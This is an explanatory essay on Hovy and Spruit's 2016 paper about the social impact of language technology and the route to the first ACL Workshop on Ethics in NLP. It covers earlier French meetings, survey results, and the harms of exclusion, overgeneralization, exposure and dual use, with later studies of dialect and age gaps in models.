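# How Hovy and Spruit's 2016 paper on the social impact of language technology led to the first Workshop on Ethics in NLP

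## What discussion of ethics did language technology have before the paper?

Natural language processing (NLP) is the field that builds and studies computer systems that analyse or produce human language, including systems for machine translation, speech recognition and spelling correction. In *The Social Impact of Natural Language Processing*, Hovy and Spruit (2016) described several ways NLP research can harm people and asked their colleagues to start talking about them. Dirk Hovy, then at the University of Copenhagen, is an NLP researcher, and Shannon Spruit, then at Delft University of Technology, is an ethicist of technology. Their paper came out in August 2016, and the first ACL Workshop on Ethics in Natural Language Processing (EthNLP) took place in Valencia on 4 April 2017. Hovy and Spruit were among its six organizers.

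The Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) is the field's main scholarly society. Its yearly conference is also called the ACL, and its European chapter, the EACL, runs a separate conference. These conferences usually include workshops, which are meetings of half a day or a day on a single theme, each with its own chair and committee to select the papers. EthNLP was a workshop at the 2017 EACL conference. Hovy and Spruit's paper had appeared at the main ACL conference in Berlin as a position paper, a kind of paper that argues for a view rather than mainly reporting an experiment.

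### A field without human subjects

Hovy and Spruit begin with medicine, where researchers drew up ethical rules after the Nuremberg trials exposed the Nazis' medical experiments. The rules weigh an experiment's likely value against the danger of exploiting the people in it. Research institutions now apply such rules through an institutional review board (IRB), a committee that approves or rejects an experiment before it starts. But these boards deal mostly with experiments on human subjects, which NLP researchers seldom ran. They worked on corpora, large collections of existing text, which gave a board little to object to. Hovy and Spruit note a few exceptions, such as research on dialogue systems.

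The field also drew much of its material from newswire, which has no strong link to any one author, or from novels that had been public for years. Research on these texts did not affect the lives of the people who wrote them. Hovy and Spruit think this is the most likely reason the field had discussed ethics so little.

Hovy and Spruit found no discussion of ethics across the discipline. As evidence, they cite a search of the ACL Anthology, the ACL's online archive of papers, for "ethic*", where the asterisk stands for any ending. It returned three results. The first, McEnery's *Ethical and legal issues in corpus construction* (2002), was a panel discussion, and the second was a book review. The third was a 2014 paper by Alain Couillault, Karën Fort and two colleagues on how researchers document their data sets, which Hovy and Spruit say mostly concerns legal questions and data quality. They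 did know of individual efforts, including a 2014 discussion by Hanna Wallach and a 2015 one by Michael Strube, and of some university courses that covered the subject.

Hovy and Spruit argue that by 2016 researchers were no longer so distant from the people whose language they studied. They had begun using social media posts, which are written by living people whom a program's output can affect directly. The argument rests on a more general claim that people use language to present themselves in a certain light but also unintentionally reveal things, such as the groups they belong to. Every utterance comes from a particular speaker in a particular situation, and both can leave traces in the text. Researchers had already built programs that use these traces to predict a writer's characteristics, and had found that those characteristics affect how well a program handles the text. If that is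 right, a corpus contains information about people, and researchers can hardly dismiss ethical concerns by saying they only work on text.

Hovy and Spruit also point to the outcry over Facebook's "emotional contagion" experiment. For one week in January 2012, Adam Kramer of Facebook, with Jamie Guillory and Jeffrey Hancock, withheld some posts from the News Feeds of 689,003 users. One group saw fewer posts with positive words, another saw fewer posts with negative words, and the control groups had posts withheld at random. Users who saw fewer positive posts then wrote fewer positive words and more negative ones, while users who saw fewer negative posts did the reverse. All the shifts were a tenth of a percentage point or less.

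The users had agreed to nothing beyond Facebook's general data policy. Guillory and Hancock were at Cornell University, whose review board decided that the project fell outside its programme because Facebook had run the experiment for internal purposes. In *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction*, Inder Verma, editor-in-chief of the journal that published the study, defended the decision to publish but wrote that Facebook's practices may not have been fully consistent with informed consent. Hovy and Spruit mention the study in only one sentence. The board's decision would have helped their case, because it meant that the ordinary safeguard did not apply to an experiment on several hundred thousand people.

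Hovy and Spruit wanted practitioners, the people who build the systems, to lead the debate. They thought public discussion of artificial intelligence was full of fear and unrealistic expectations, with some people dismissing it entirely and others exaggerating its dangers, and they presented the paper as an attempt to "take back the initiative". Ethicists could contribute a general framework, which is why the paper was written jointly. They did not address the obvious worry that the builders of a technology may not be its most impartial judges.

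Hovy and Spruit set privacy aside, although most of the ethical discussion in data science had been about it. They did so because they saw it as a matter of access control, policy and security, which everyone who handles data has to deal with, not because they thought it unimportant. They wanted to write about what is particular to language. Their subject was social justice, meaning whether individuals and groups have equal opportunities to access resources, make themselves heard and be represented in society. This was a reasonable way to narrow a short paper, but it left out much of what others in the field had been discussing.

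### The French meetings

Most of that discussion took place in France, and the archive search probably missed it because the pattern "ethic*" does not match the French word *éthique*.

Discussion of ethics in language technology grew out of a question about labour. NLP systems learn from text that people have labelled by hand, and researchers had begun buying these labels on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where workers do small paid tasks. Fort and Amblard (2018), in *Éthique et traitement automatique des langues*, begin their timeline of ethics in the field with a 2010 paper on this practice by Gilles Adda and Joseph Mariani. Critics objected to the very low wages and to workers' lack of legal recourse against the people who set the tasks. Adda and Mariani's title contains the word "ethical", but their paper is not among Hovy and Spruit's three search results, presumably because the archive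 did not hold the workshop volume it appeared in.

Some of the critics later helped write an Ethics and Big Data Charter, a form on which the makers of a data set declare who did the work, for what pay, and under which licences and laws. The 2014 paper that Hovy and Spruit found is about this charter. It came from a group that was organizing meetings by the end of that year.

The first was a study day on 22 November 2014, sponsored by ATALA, the French association for NLP. About sixty people took part, according to Fort, Adda and Cohen (2016) in *Éthique et traitement automatique des langues et de la parole*. In the opening slides, *Journée d'étude Éthique et TAL* (TAL, for *traitement automatique des langues*, is the French for NLP), Fort (2014) used the words of the Canadian researcher Michel Simard to pose a question labelled taboo on the slide: what are the technologies we help to build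 for, and how far does our moral responsibility extend when they make abuses and crimes possible? The talks covered personal data, language resources, and the use of NLP for ethical ends.

A full-day workshop, ETeRNAL (*Éthique et TRaitemeNt Automatique des Langues*), followed on 22 June 2015 in Caen. It was one of five workshops at TALN, the French-language NLP conference, which had nearly 200 participants that year according to its programme booklet, TALN's *Conférence sur le Traitement Automatique des Langues Naturelles* (2015). In *Workshop on NLP and Ethics*, Fort (2015) had announced it in English on an international linguistics mailing list in March and invited papers on sensitive data, crowdsourcing, the uses of NLP tools and bias in evaluation, among other topics. The papers covered subjects such as the risk of re-identifying patients from anonymized clinical records, the annotation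 of suicide letters, and privacy in free online translation services.

One of them comes close to Hovy and Spruit's undertaking. Lefeuvre, Antoine and Allegre (2015), in *Ethique conséquentialiste et traitement automatique des langues*, proposed a typology of the risks of language technology, after showing a first version at the study day. They had worked on technology for disabled people, and they took their method from industrial and health safety. There an analyst asks what causes a risk, who or what suffers from it, and how critical it is, meaning how severe the harm would be combined with how probable it is. They left criticality for later, because measuring it could take large or long studies with users. What remains is a grid for spotting possible harms, in five classes:

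- Physical risks. Warehouse workers who take instructions from a spoken dialogue system have their hands free and work at a denser pace, which can bring back pain.
- Cognitive risks. Word prediction speeds up typing, but a child who leans on it may master the language less well.
- Psychological risks. A patient who is about to lose the power of speech can record a voice for a synthesizer, and both the recording session and the later use of the voice may be distressing.
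- Risks to a person's relations with society. A program that recognizes writing style can unmask the author of a pseudonymous post.
- Risks to the social system as a whole. The trade in search words for advertising reinforces the gap between languages with many digital resources and languages with few.

Hovy and Spruit raised versions of the last two a year later, without citing this paper. Lefeuvre and colleagues sort harms by who suffers and how, and many of their examples are conjectures that they say need testing. Hovy and Spruit instead trace harms to the data, the model or the choice of research topic, so a researcher can see where to intervene.

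The next workshop was at LREC, the Language Resources and Evaluation Conference, in Portorož, Slovenia, on 24 May 2016. Laurence Devillers and four co-organizers named it ETHI-CA², for ethics in corpus collection, annotation and application. It covered speech, the computer analysis of emotion, robots, and machines that assist vulnerable people, as well as text. In the *Call for Papers*, the organizers too complained of a gap, a "surprising if not shocking white spot in the landscape of workshops". Yet Mariani, one of the organizers, had served on ETeRNAL's scientific committee, and Adda, Couillault and Fort sat on ETHI-CA²'s programme committee. The organizers may have had only multimodal data in mind. Organizers also tend to claim gaps rather freely in calls for papers, whereas Hovy and Spruit had at least run a search.

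Hovy and Spruit could hardly have drawn on the ETHI-CA² workshop. Their reference list includes a web page they retrieved on 24 February 2016, so they were writing at about the time the workshop was collecting abstracts. The journal *TAL* published its special issue on ethics later, at the end of 2016. The issue contains three articles: one by Maxime Amblard on the responsibility of those who build language systems, an expanded version of the risk typology, and a study of the pitfalls in measuring agreement between human annotators.

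The introduction to that issue is better evidence for Hovy and Spruit's claim than their own search. Fort and colleagues had been organizing meetings on ethics for two years, yet they wrote that the field had addressed the subject very little, even if a few recent initiatives might suggest otherwise. They thought only a very small minority cared about the question either way. As editors of a special issue, they did have some incentive to call its topic neglected. They also wrote that ethical problems with data had received much more attention than problems with language processing itself, which is roughly the imbalance Hovy and Spruit had set out to correct.

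### Did researchers care?

People in language technology may have been thinking about ethics even if they published little about it. In 2015, Fort and Couillault tried to find out with two surveys, reported in *Yes, We Care! Results of the Ethics and Natural Language Processing Surveys*. An online survey in French, run in June and July, had 102 complete responses, and an international one, which began in September, had 200.

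| Share answering yes | French survey | International survey |
|---|---|---|
| Do you consider yourself responsible for the uses of the tools you create? | 75% | 53% |
| Have you ever refused a project on ethical grounds? | 40% | 24% |
| Is there a class on ethics in the programmes you teach in? | 15% | 19% |
| Is the public aware of what the tools can and cannot do? | 5% | 7% |
| Should ethics be a topic in the calls for papers of the field's conferences? | 60% | 77% |

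Fort and Couillault suggest that more of the French respondents may have turned work down because European funding rules require applicants to assess the ethics of their own projects. The wording may also explain some of the difference, since the French question covered refusing *or limiting* a project and the international one covered only refusing. Only the French version of the question about responsibility let people answer that the whole team shared it, and 34% did.

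The figures probably don't represent the whole field well. Fort and Couillault call the French sample representative because the number of people who finished the survey was about half the attendance of a TALN conference, and they note that 200 is a fifth of the registrations at an ACL conference. But however large the sample, people who volunteer for a survey on ethics are more likely than others to care about it. Fort and Couillault also concede that they wrote the questions in haste and that the questions leaned towards concern for ethics. So 77% is probably too high for the field at large. These biases matter less for the absolute numbers. In the international survey, 73 people said they were interested in joining a working group on ethics in NLP. That much interest, when the subject was hardly taught, suggests that Hovy and Spruit's paper already had a potential audience.

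### Which workshop was first?

Hovy and Spruit's claim about the gap is accurate for the discipline as a whole, including the ACL's own conferences, but not for the French-speaking community, which had held a study day and a workshop before they wrote.

The workshop in Valencia was likewise the first only within the ACL. The title page of ACL's *Ethics in Natural Language Processing* (2017) reads "Proceedings of the First ACL Workshop", and the earlier workshops, ETeRNAL and ETHI-CA², were held at TALN and LREC, which are not ACL conferences. Among all workshops on ethics and language technology, EthNLP was third at best, nearly two years after ETeRNAL in Caen. Its organizers were in touch with the earlier group, since Adda, Fort and Kevin Cohen, who had served on ETeRNAL's scientific committee, were on the programme committee in Valencia. Later accounts within the ACL acknowledge the French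 work; the chairs of the 2021 ethics committee at NAACL, the conference of the ACL's North American chapter, list the study day and ETeRNAL ahead of Hovy and Spruit's paper and the ACL workshops. The French group does not seem to have minded the word "first". Six weeks after Valencia, Fort (2017), in *Éthique et recherche en Traitement Automatique des Langues*, listed EthNLP among the initiatives that others had taken and wrote "Très encourageant !" underneath.

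## How can data and models harm people? Exclusion and overgeneralization

Two of the harms in Hovy and Spruit's paper arise while researchers are building a system. Exclusion occurs when the system works worse for people whose language is scarce in the training data. Overgeneralization occurs when a model assigns people traits or group memberships they do not have. Hovy and Spruit call exclusion a side effect of the data and overgeneralization a side effect of modelling. This division is useful but approximate, because each harm has some of both causes.

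### How exclusion arises

People's writing reflects their age, sex and background, so every collection of text has what Hovy and Spruit call demographic bias. This bias often does no harm. For example, newspaper articles from the 1980s reflect the habits of the journalists who wrote them, but a program that only has to process similar articles will work fine.

A model can work poorly for people who write differently from those whose text it was trained on. During training, a learning algorithm uses many examples with the right answers to adjust the model until it makes few mistakes. To expect equally few mistakes on new text, the developer has to assume that the training examples and the new texts are "independent and identically distributed" (i.i.d.), meaning that each is a separate random draw from the same source. If middle-aged journalists wrote the training text and teenagers write the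 new text, this assumption is false, and the accuracy measured on news articles is a poor guide to how well the model will handle teenagers' writing. Hovy and Spruit compare this to psychology, where researchers mostly studied Western, educated people from rich democracies and assumed the findings held for everyone.

A small group can lose out even when the assumption holds. In an invented example, 90% of the text in both training and testing comes from group A and 10% from group B. The algorithm is designed to reduce the average error, so a point of accuracy for group A counts nine times as much as a point for group B. If the model is 95% accurate on A and 75% accurate on B, its average accuracy is 0.9 × 95 + 0.1 × 75 = 93%, even though its error rate is five times as high for B. If the developer then raises accuracy on A to 97% and lets B fall to 65%, the average rises to 93.8%. Anyone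 who compares the two versions by their averages will pick the second, which is worse for B.

The people in group B may not notice either. Hovy and Prabhumoye (2021), in *Five sources of bias in natural language processing*, point out that an outright failure is visible, while a user who gets slightly worse output has nothing to compare it with. Hovy and Spruit think the harm becomes serious once the model is in a product. If developers design mainly for white men from California, the product will be harder to use for women and for people of Latino or Arabic descent, and it will add to the disadvantages some of them already have.

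### The two studies from 2015

Hovy and Spruit cite as evidence two studies that Dirk Hovy wrote with colleagues in Copenhagen. Both tested part-of-speech taggers, programs that label each word in a sentence as a noun, a verb and so on. Many other programs use these labels as input, so a tagger's mistakes can cause errors in those programs too.

Dirk Hovy and Anders Søgaard (2015), in *Tagging Performance Correlates with Author Age*, studied English and German taggers, which developers had trained on articles from the *Wall Street Journal* and the *Frankfurter Rundschau* that were by then decades old. Controlling for gender and region, they found that the taggers did better on text by older authors than on text by younger ones in both languages. Hovy and Prabhumoye put the disadvantaged group at under 35 and describe the typical author of the training articles as a white, middle-aged, well-educated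 man. They add that much of the world's population is under 30, so the problem would grow if developers kept using the same articles.

The dialect study, *Challenges of studying and processing dialects in social media* (Jørgensen, Hovy and Søgaard, 2015), examined African American Vernacular English (AAVE), a variety of English with its own consistent grammar and pronunciation. The researchers collected 79,396 tweets from the United States that contained a word from any of 25 pairs, such as "brotha" and "brother" or "skreet" and "street". A professional annotator then tagged 100 sentences with AAVE spellings and 100 without, and the researchers compared three taggers against these labels.

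| Tagger | Trained or adapted for | Accuracy with AAVE spellings | Accuracy without | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford | Newswire | 61.4% | 74.5% | 13.1 |
| GATE | Twitter | 79.1% | 83.3% | 4.2 |
| ARK | Twitter | 77.5% | 77.9% | 0.4 |

The newswire tagger has by far the largest gap, as one would expect if the training data causes it. But the ARK tagger has practically no gap, so it is too general to say, as Hovy and Spruit do, that the state-of-the-art models of the time were significantly less accurate for ethnic minorities. A smaller gap also doesn't always mean better results for AAVE, since GATE tags the AAVE sentences more accurately than ARK even though its gap is ten times as large.

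The study is small, and Jørgensen and colleagues sorted sentences by spelling without knowing who had written each tweet. They estimated that about one in twenty uses of "bafroom" came from people quoting or discussing the word. They measured how well taggers handle certain spellings, which is good evidence about AAVE as people write it on Twitter but only indirect evidence about how well a tagger works for Black users.

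### Does exclusion persist in current models?

The gaps have not closed entirely, even though language models now learn from far more varied text than the *Wall Street Journal*. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) asked people to chat with a shop's automated customer-service agent and get it to change or return orders. The agent succeeded only if it left the shop's database in exactly the right state and gave the customer all the information the task required. It succeeded on 50.6% of tasks with white speakers of standard American English and on 39.4% with Black speakers of AAVE. This gap remained significant after the researchers accounted for age, education, experience with AI and the difficulty of the tasks. It was 8 points among people aged 18 to 34 and 19 points among those over 55, although the older AAVE group had only 22 people.

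That design has the advantage of involving real users, but the two groups may have differed in more than dialect. The agent also ran on GPT-4o, a model from 2024, and newer models may do better.

Tran, Chau and colleagues (2026), in *How Robust Are LLMs to Vietnamese Dialects?*, tested the effect of wording alone. They had people from six dialect regions rewrite 400 test items in their own dialects and gave both versions to ten models. Accuracy fell by 2.8 points on average. It fell by 6.2 points for one group of Central dialects and rose slightly for the Northern one, which is closest to standard written Vietnamese. The most accurate model, again GPT-4o, lost only about one point. The researchers deliberately picked items rich in words that vary by region, and reviewers judged that 6.5% of the rewrites had lost some of the meaning, so the loss on ordinary text is probably smaller. The two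 results are compatible if small misunderstandings add up over a long conversation in which the agent has to get everything right, but neither study tested that.

Age differences also persist. In *LLMs for automatic annotation of Mandarin narrative transcripts* (2026), four models agreed less with human annotators on young adults' stories than on those told by children or the elderly. The human annotators agreed with each other most on the young adults' stories, so those stories were not simply harder to label.

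A model that writes can also exclude people by changing their language. In a test described in *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026), six models chose between two continuations of a text. After the AAVE sentence "But I ain't doing no dishes", five preferred a continuation in standard English to an equally good one in AAVE. A writer who accepts such suggestions ends up with text that is less their own. Tagging accuracy does not measure this, though the cause is presumably similar. Researchers now often call exclusion "quality-of-service harms", which *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) defines as disparities in a model's usefulness to people from different social groups.

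### What rebalancing the data can fix

Hovy and Spruit thought the remedies for exclusion could be simple. One is downsampling, or discarding examples from the over-represented group until the groups are even. With 9,000 sentences from group A and 1,000 from group B, a developer would keep 1,000 of each. This stops A from dominating the average, but it discards 80% of the data and teaches the model nothing new about B. Downsampling can't help if the data contains no sentences from B.

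The other is to use priors, expectations that the developer sets before looking at the text. Hovy and Spruit cite work that used existing demographic statistics in training. For instance, if a census gives the share of each age group in a county, a developer can push the model's overall predictions for that county towards those shares. But the people counted in such statistics may differ from those who wrote the text. Jørgensen and colleagues warned that the Twitter users in a city are not a cross-section of its residents.

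A developer who wants to rebalance data by group also has to know each author's group. Few texts come with that information, so researchers often infer it. The AAVE tweets in *LLMs Silently Correct African American English*, for example, come from a collection whose makers inferred users' ethnicity from their locations and networks. Correcting for exclusion can depend on guessing people's traits, a practice Hovy and Spruit warn about in discussing overgeneralization.

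Developers could instead collect more text from the missing groups, but Hovy and Prabhumoye note that even a representative sample goes out of date as languages change. Training on more dialect text can also lower accuracy on the standard variety, according to *LLMs Silently Correct African American English*, and translating users' text into standard English first erases the dialect. The paper proposes adjusting a model's internal activations while it runs. This shifted the models towards continuing each text in its own dialect and largely preserved their standard English. The improvement over the unadjusted models was about twice that of the best alternative.

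### When a model guesses too much

Hovy and Spruit illustrate overgeneralization with programs that infer personal traits from text. Companies want these programs for tasks such as recommending products and detecting fraud, and the mistakes can seem trivial. An email might address someone as the wrong gender, or congratulate them on their retirement when they turn 30. But given suitable training data, the same method can predict religion or sexual orientation, where few people would accept the same error rate. Hovy and Spruit therefore propose that developers ask, "would a false answer be worse than no answer?"

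The question matters most when a trait is rare. Suppose 50 people out of 1,000 have some trait, and a classifier is right 90% of the time both for people who have it and for people who do not. It correctly flags 45 of the 50 and wrongly flags 95 of the other 950, so 68% of the 140 people it flags do not have the trait. Its overall accuracy is still 90%, and a program that never flagged anyone would score 95%, so accuracy does not help in deciding whether to use the classifier.

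A developer can instead tell the classifier to flag someone only when it is very confident. Suppose the stricter version finds 30 of the 50 and wrongly flags about 1% of the rest, which is nine or ten people. The share of wrong flags drops to about 24%, but the classifier now misses 20 people instead of 5. Whether this is better depends on what happens to the people flagged. If they are offered help, missing 20 people may do more harm than the extra wrong flags would have. The stricter version is clearly better if the police visit them, though one wrong flag in four may still be far too many.

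This cut-off is a confidence threshold, one of four remedies that Hovy and Spruit list for overgeneralization. It works only if the model is more confident when it is right. Lee (2026), in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, asked six language models which of three short exam answers about happiness came from a 17-year-old man, which from a 28-year-old woman and which from a 45-year-old man. Guessing would get a third of the matches right. Three of the models got between 23% and 35% right and stated an average confidence of 73% to 88%. They mostly attributed the teenager's formal, cautious answer to the woman. The best model, Claude Fable 5, got 94% right with an average confidence of 67%. Five of the six models were not more accurate when they were more confident.

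Lee chose three texts that run against stereotype, so the study does not measure how often models misjudge people's ages. It does show that a threshold on stated confidence can fail badly, since a cut-off of 70% would on average have rejected the best model's answers and accepted the worst one's. Hovy and Spruit were writing about classifiers that output a numerical probability, which developers can check and adjust against known cases. Even so, a threshold may reintroduce exclusion, because a model trained on little of a group's language may produce low-confidence results for that group more often, and the threshold would then reject more of them.

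Models "always make a prediction", as Hovy and Prabhumoye put it, even when the text does not contain the answer. Turkish has a single pronoun for "he" and "she", and a translation program may turn a Turkish sentence about a doctor and a nurse into "He is a doctor, she is a nurse". A dummy label such as "unknown" gives the program an alternative to guessing. To learn when to use the label, the program needs examples of texts that do not contain the answer.

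Error weighting penalizes some mistakes more than others during training. If a developer counted a wrong flag as ten times as bad as a missed one, the model would flag less often. Choosing that weight is a moral judgement about whose loss matters more, and the people affected might choose differently.

Regularization penalizes a model for relying too heavily on particular features, which makes it less likely to learn coincidences in the training sample. If all the retired people in a small sample happen to mention gardening, regularization can keep the model from treating every gardener as retired. It helps less with a pattern that runs through the whole data set, because a model can learn such a pattern without being unusually complex.

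All four remedies are meant to reduce false answers, but a true answer can also be worse than no answer. A program that correctly infers that someone is gay may harm that person more than one that gets it wrong, and greater accuracy makes this problem worse. Hovy and Spruit's test question does not cover this case, perhaps because they had set privacy aside.

### Two later schemes

In 2021, Hovy returned to the subject with Shrimai Prabhumoye, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University. They summarized the 2016 paper as identifying three sources of bias, which were data, modelling and research design. They added two more, annotation and input representations, the numerical form in which a program receives words.

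| Source of bias | Example | Counter-measure |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Taggers do worse on text by people unlike the authors of old news articles | Document who wrote the text; rebalance it or collect more |
| Annotation | Annotators who do not know a group's way of talking mistake its banter for hate speech | Match annotators to authors, or train them |
| Input representations | Word vectors relate "woman" to "homemaker" as they relate "man" to "programmer" | Correct the vectors for a specific use, which often only masks the bias |
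| Models | Translation programs make authors sound older and more male | Test on several data sets and report results by group |
| Research design | Researchers choose English because data and tools are at hand | Name the language; ask whether the result would hold in another |

The additions matter in practice because a developer could balance the data perfectly, as Hovy and Spruit advise for exclusion, and still train on labels that mark one group's jokes as abuse. The row on models also weakens the 2016 paper's division between problems of data and problems of models. Hovy and Prabhumoye cite evidence that models can exaggerate the biases in their training data, so some unequal performance comes from the model.

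Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington who also helped organize the Valencia workshop, made a more fundamental change. *Societal Impact of NLP*, a set of University of Washington slides for a 2023 course, credits Hovy and Spruit with raising awareness in English-language NLP but describes their list as "Not exhaustive, not a typology". The slides define a typology as a systematic classification along one or more dimensions. Exclusion, overgeneralization and dual use do not lie along a common dimension.

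In *Societal impacts of NLP*, Bender (2020) starts from the people affected and separates direct stakeholders, who use a system or work on it, from indirect ones. Direct stakeholders include people who choose to use a system, people who have to use it, and the annotators who label its data. Indirect stakeholders include individuals and communities harmed when other people use the system, and people whose writing ends up in the training data without their knowledge.

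This shows differences that a list of causes misses. People can stop using dictation software that does not work for their dialect, but if an emergency line makes callers talk to a virtual agent first and the agent does not recognize what they say, they may not get help. Hovy and Spruit would call both cases exclusion, and the error rate might be the same in both. The course slides also list a harm that correct guesses about people can cause, which is that a classifier reveals in one setting what a person had chosen to disclose only in another.

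Bender's scheme is better for working out who might get hurt and how badly, as is the French risk typology of 2015, a later version of which the course slides cite. The lists of causes by Hovy and his co-authors are more useful to a researcher who already knows that a system fails for some group and wants to find out why.

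## How can research choices and later uses do harm? Exposure, bias and dual use

A researcher who balances the training data and teaches a model when not to answer can still do harm through the choice of what to study. Hovy and Spruit call this the problem of exposure. A topic, group or language can get too much research attention (overexposure) or too little (underexposure). They think only careful research design can address these problems. They also discuss dual use, in which people apply a technique to harmful ends that its makers did not intend.

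### Overexposure

Research topics come in waves, which Hovy and Spruit illustrate by charting the words "grammar" and "neural" in the titles of ACL papers from 2000 to 2015. They think such waves can distort people's judgement because of the availability heuristic, which the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described in 1973. People tend to infer that something is important if they can easily recall it. For example, they guess that a city they recognize is larger than one they do not. This often works for cities, since large ones are in the news more, but it works less well for topics that people hear about often only because they are in fashion among researchers.

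The same could happen with groups of people. Suppose one study after another found a demographic group's language "harder to process". Each finding might be correct, but readers could come to see the group itself as difficult or abnormal, especially if they were already prejudiced against it. Hovy and Spruit conclude that overexposure creates biases, which can lead to discrimination.

Hovy and Spruit base this argument on psychology and do not measure the effect in NLP. They cite no study of whether reading that a group's language is hard to process changes what anyone thinks of its speakers. Few people outside the field read these papers, so any effect on the public would have to come through the press or products. An effect on researchers seems more plausible, since they read the papers and then decide what to build.

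The argument also creates a difficulty for the paper's own evidence on exclusion, because the 2015 study of taggers and AAVE spellings is the kind that finds a group's language harder to process. Researchers can't correct exclusion without measuring it, but they can write "Taggers trained on newswire fail on AAVE", which blames the tagger, instead of blaming the language by calling AAVE "noisy". Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues point out in *Language (Technology) is Power* (2020) that researchers describe many ways of writing as "noisy text" and often try to "normalize" them.

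Hovy and Spruit advise researchers to ask whether a project feeds existing prejudices or overexposes a group, but they admit that the answer may be clear only in hindsight. The concept of overexposure is also easy to apply too broadly. They attribute some of the "frantic" public discussion of AI's dangers to it, but people can discuss a danger often without overestimating it.

### Underexposure

Underexposure is easier to measure, for example by counting the languages that have no treebank. A treebank is a collection of sentences annotated with their grammatical structure, such as which noun is the subject of which verb. Developers used treebanks to train and test parsers, programs that work out the structure of new sentences. In a random sample of tweets from 2013, 11 of the 31 most frequent languages had no treebank. Data sets annotated for meaning were even rarer. One of the main ones,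 the ACE corpus, covered only English, Arabic, Chinese and Spanish.

The dominance of English in language technology reinforces itself. A researcher can download English tools and test a new idea at once, but someone working on a less-studied language may have to build the basic models first. More researchers therefore choose English, and their work produces more English tools. Companies have a similar incentive, because English gives them access to the biggest market.

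This affects the methods as well as the tools. Hovy and Spruit describe English as unusual among the world's languages in how it forms words and sentences. For years the field relied on n-gram models, which count how often short sequences of words occur. These models suit English because its words have few forms. A Finnish noun has many more, so any one sequence is rarer and the counts are less reliable. Hovy and Spruit ask whether researchers would have relied on n-grams so heavily if English had been more like Finnish.

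By 2026 a missing treebank mattered less because language models learn mainly from plain text, but small languages have little of that either. The ACL has approved special interest groups for endangered languages (2019), Turkic languages (2022) and Southeast Asian languages (2024). These groups show growing attention, but not necessarily better coverage. Coverage is also a matter of degree, since models that work in Vietnamese can do worse on its Central dialects. The worry about English also remains. In a survey reported in *Dual use issues in the field of Natural Language Generation* (van Miltenburg, 2025), researchers raised the concern that the technology would strengthen a few majority languages at the expense of those it does not support.

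### What does "bias" mean?

Hovy and Spruit use "bias" in several senses. Demographic bias is a property of data. When they ask whether a project "feeds into existing biases", they mean people's prejudices. Bias confirmation means strengthening those prejudices, as a model can do by making many false guesses about people. Hovy and Spruit list bias confirmation among their main concepts but never define it, and their conclusion suggests a response to every main concept except this one.

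Research on detecting offensive language shows why the senses of bias need separating. Blodgett and colleagues describe studies in which detection systems rated tweets with features of AAVE as more offensive than other tweets. In one experiment, annotators were significantly less likely to label these tweets offensive if the researchers had first alerted them to possible dialect differences. Annotators' assumptions can therefore affect the labels, and a system trained on those labels can repeat the assumptions. A platform may then remove the tweets. Blodgett and colleagues raise the possibility that someone who already thinks AAVE is offensive would take the removal as neutral evidence of that. Balancing the data would reduce its demographic bias, but a system trained on the same kind of labels would still confirm the prejudice.

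Later researchers used the word even more loosely. Blodgett and three colleagues surveyed 146 papers on bias in systems for written text, all available before May 2020. They found the papers by searching the ACL Anthology for "bias" and "fairness" and following citations. They recorded which harms each paper stated as its motivation and which harms its methods measured or reduced. They distinguished allocational harms, in which a system distributes things like jobs or credit unfairly, from representational harms, in which it demeans a group, portrays it less favorably than others or fails to recognize that it exists.

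Blodgett and colleagues found that 16% of the papers gave only vague motivations or none, and that 32% had no apparent ethical motivation, often because they were concerned with performance. Thirty papers mentioned allocational harms, but only four proposed a way to measure or reduce them. Researchers also used "racial bias" to mean both prejudice against the people a text describes and worse treatment of the people who write it. Blodgett and colleagues recommend that researchers state which behaviour is harmful, how, to whom and why. They also recommend drawing on work outside NLP and engaging with the communities affected.

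Hovy and Spruit's paper is one of the 146, but it mostly avoids the vagueness criticized in the survey. Blodgett and colleagues do not place it in their "vague/unstated" category, and they say that surveys and frameworks like this one often name who is harmed. Hovy and Spruit define social justice, name groups for whom technology may work badly, and cite sociologists and psychologists. They are vaguer about overexposure and do not say who would discriminate against whom, or how.

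The recommendation about communities is more of a challenge to Hovy and Spruit. Blodgett and colleagues object that technical fixes assume a system should exist and leave decisions with technologists. Hovy and Spruit mostly suggest technical fixes for exclusion and overgeneralization, and they want practitioners to lead the debate.

### Dual use

In the lecture *Ethics in NLP*, Blodgett (2020) counted more than 150 papers on ethics in the field since the topic began to attract attention around 2016, with bias as their main focus. Dual use received much less attention, although Hovy and Spruit had given it its own section, where they explain it mainly through examples.

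| Technique | Beneficial use | Harmful use or effect |
|---|---|---|
| Stylometry, the statistical analysis of writing style | Tracing the origin of historical texts | Unmasking political dissidents |
| Text classification | Decoding slang and hidden messages | Censorship |
| Analysis of fake reviews | Detecting them | Generating them |
| Language analysis in search and education | Improving searches and teaching | Reinforcing the idea that only standard language is correct |

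The same stylometry program can identify an eighteenth-century essayist or a dissident. The benefits of NLP can also offset the harms, since researchers have used it to uncover censorship. Unlike the other harms, the one in the last row doesn't require misuse, because a teaching tool can cause it by working badly on non-standard language.

Hovy and Spruit can include that case because they define the problem broadly, as unintended consequences that negatively affect people's lives. In *Thorny Roses*, Kaffee, Arora and colleagues (2023) object that this definition leaves out malicious reuse, although Hovy and Spruit's examples clearly include it. Kaffee and colleagues limit dual use to the malicious reuse of work developed without harmful intent. They exclude gender bias in translation, which nobody intends, and tools whose main purpose they consider harmful, such as predicting whether offenders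 will reoffend. The narrower definition is more useful for planning safeguards, because a malicious user will try to get around them.

Hovy and Spruit also connect unintended consequences to funding. They cite a history of the ACL that found that workshops funded by DARPA, the US military's research agency, helped shape the field in the 1990s. They note that some scholars refuse military money on moral grounds, and they leave that decision to the individual.

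#### Can individuals do anything about it?

In their conclusion, Hovy and Spruit write that individual researchers can hardly solve dual-use problems, which "require the concerted effort of our community". This view is reasonable because researchers cannot control who uses a method they publish, and if one researcher declines to develop a method, somebody else may develop it anyway.

Individual researchers have some influence because they can turn down a project, as some respondents to the 2015 surveys had, or keep a model private. The research community as a whole cannot control governments and companies that never submit papers to its conferences, but it can set conditions for publication, teach students and decide what work to reward. Hovy and Spruit do not say which of these measures they have in mind.

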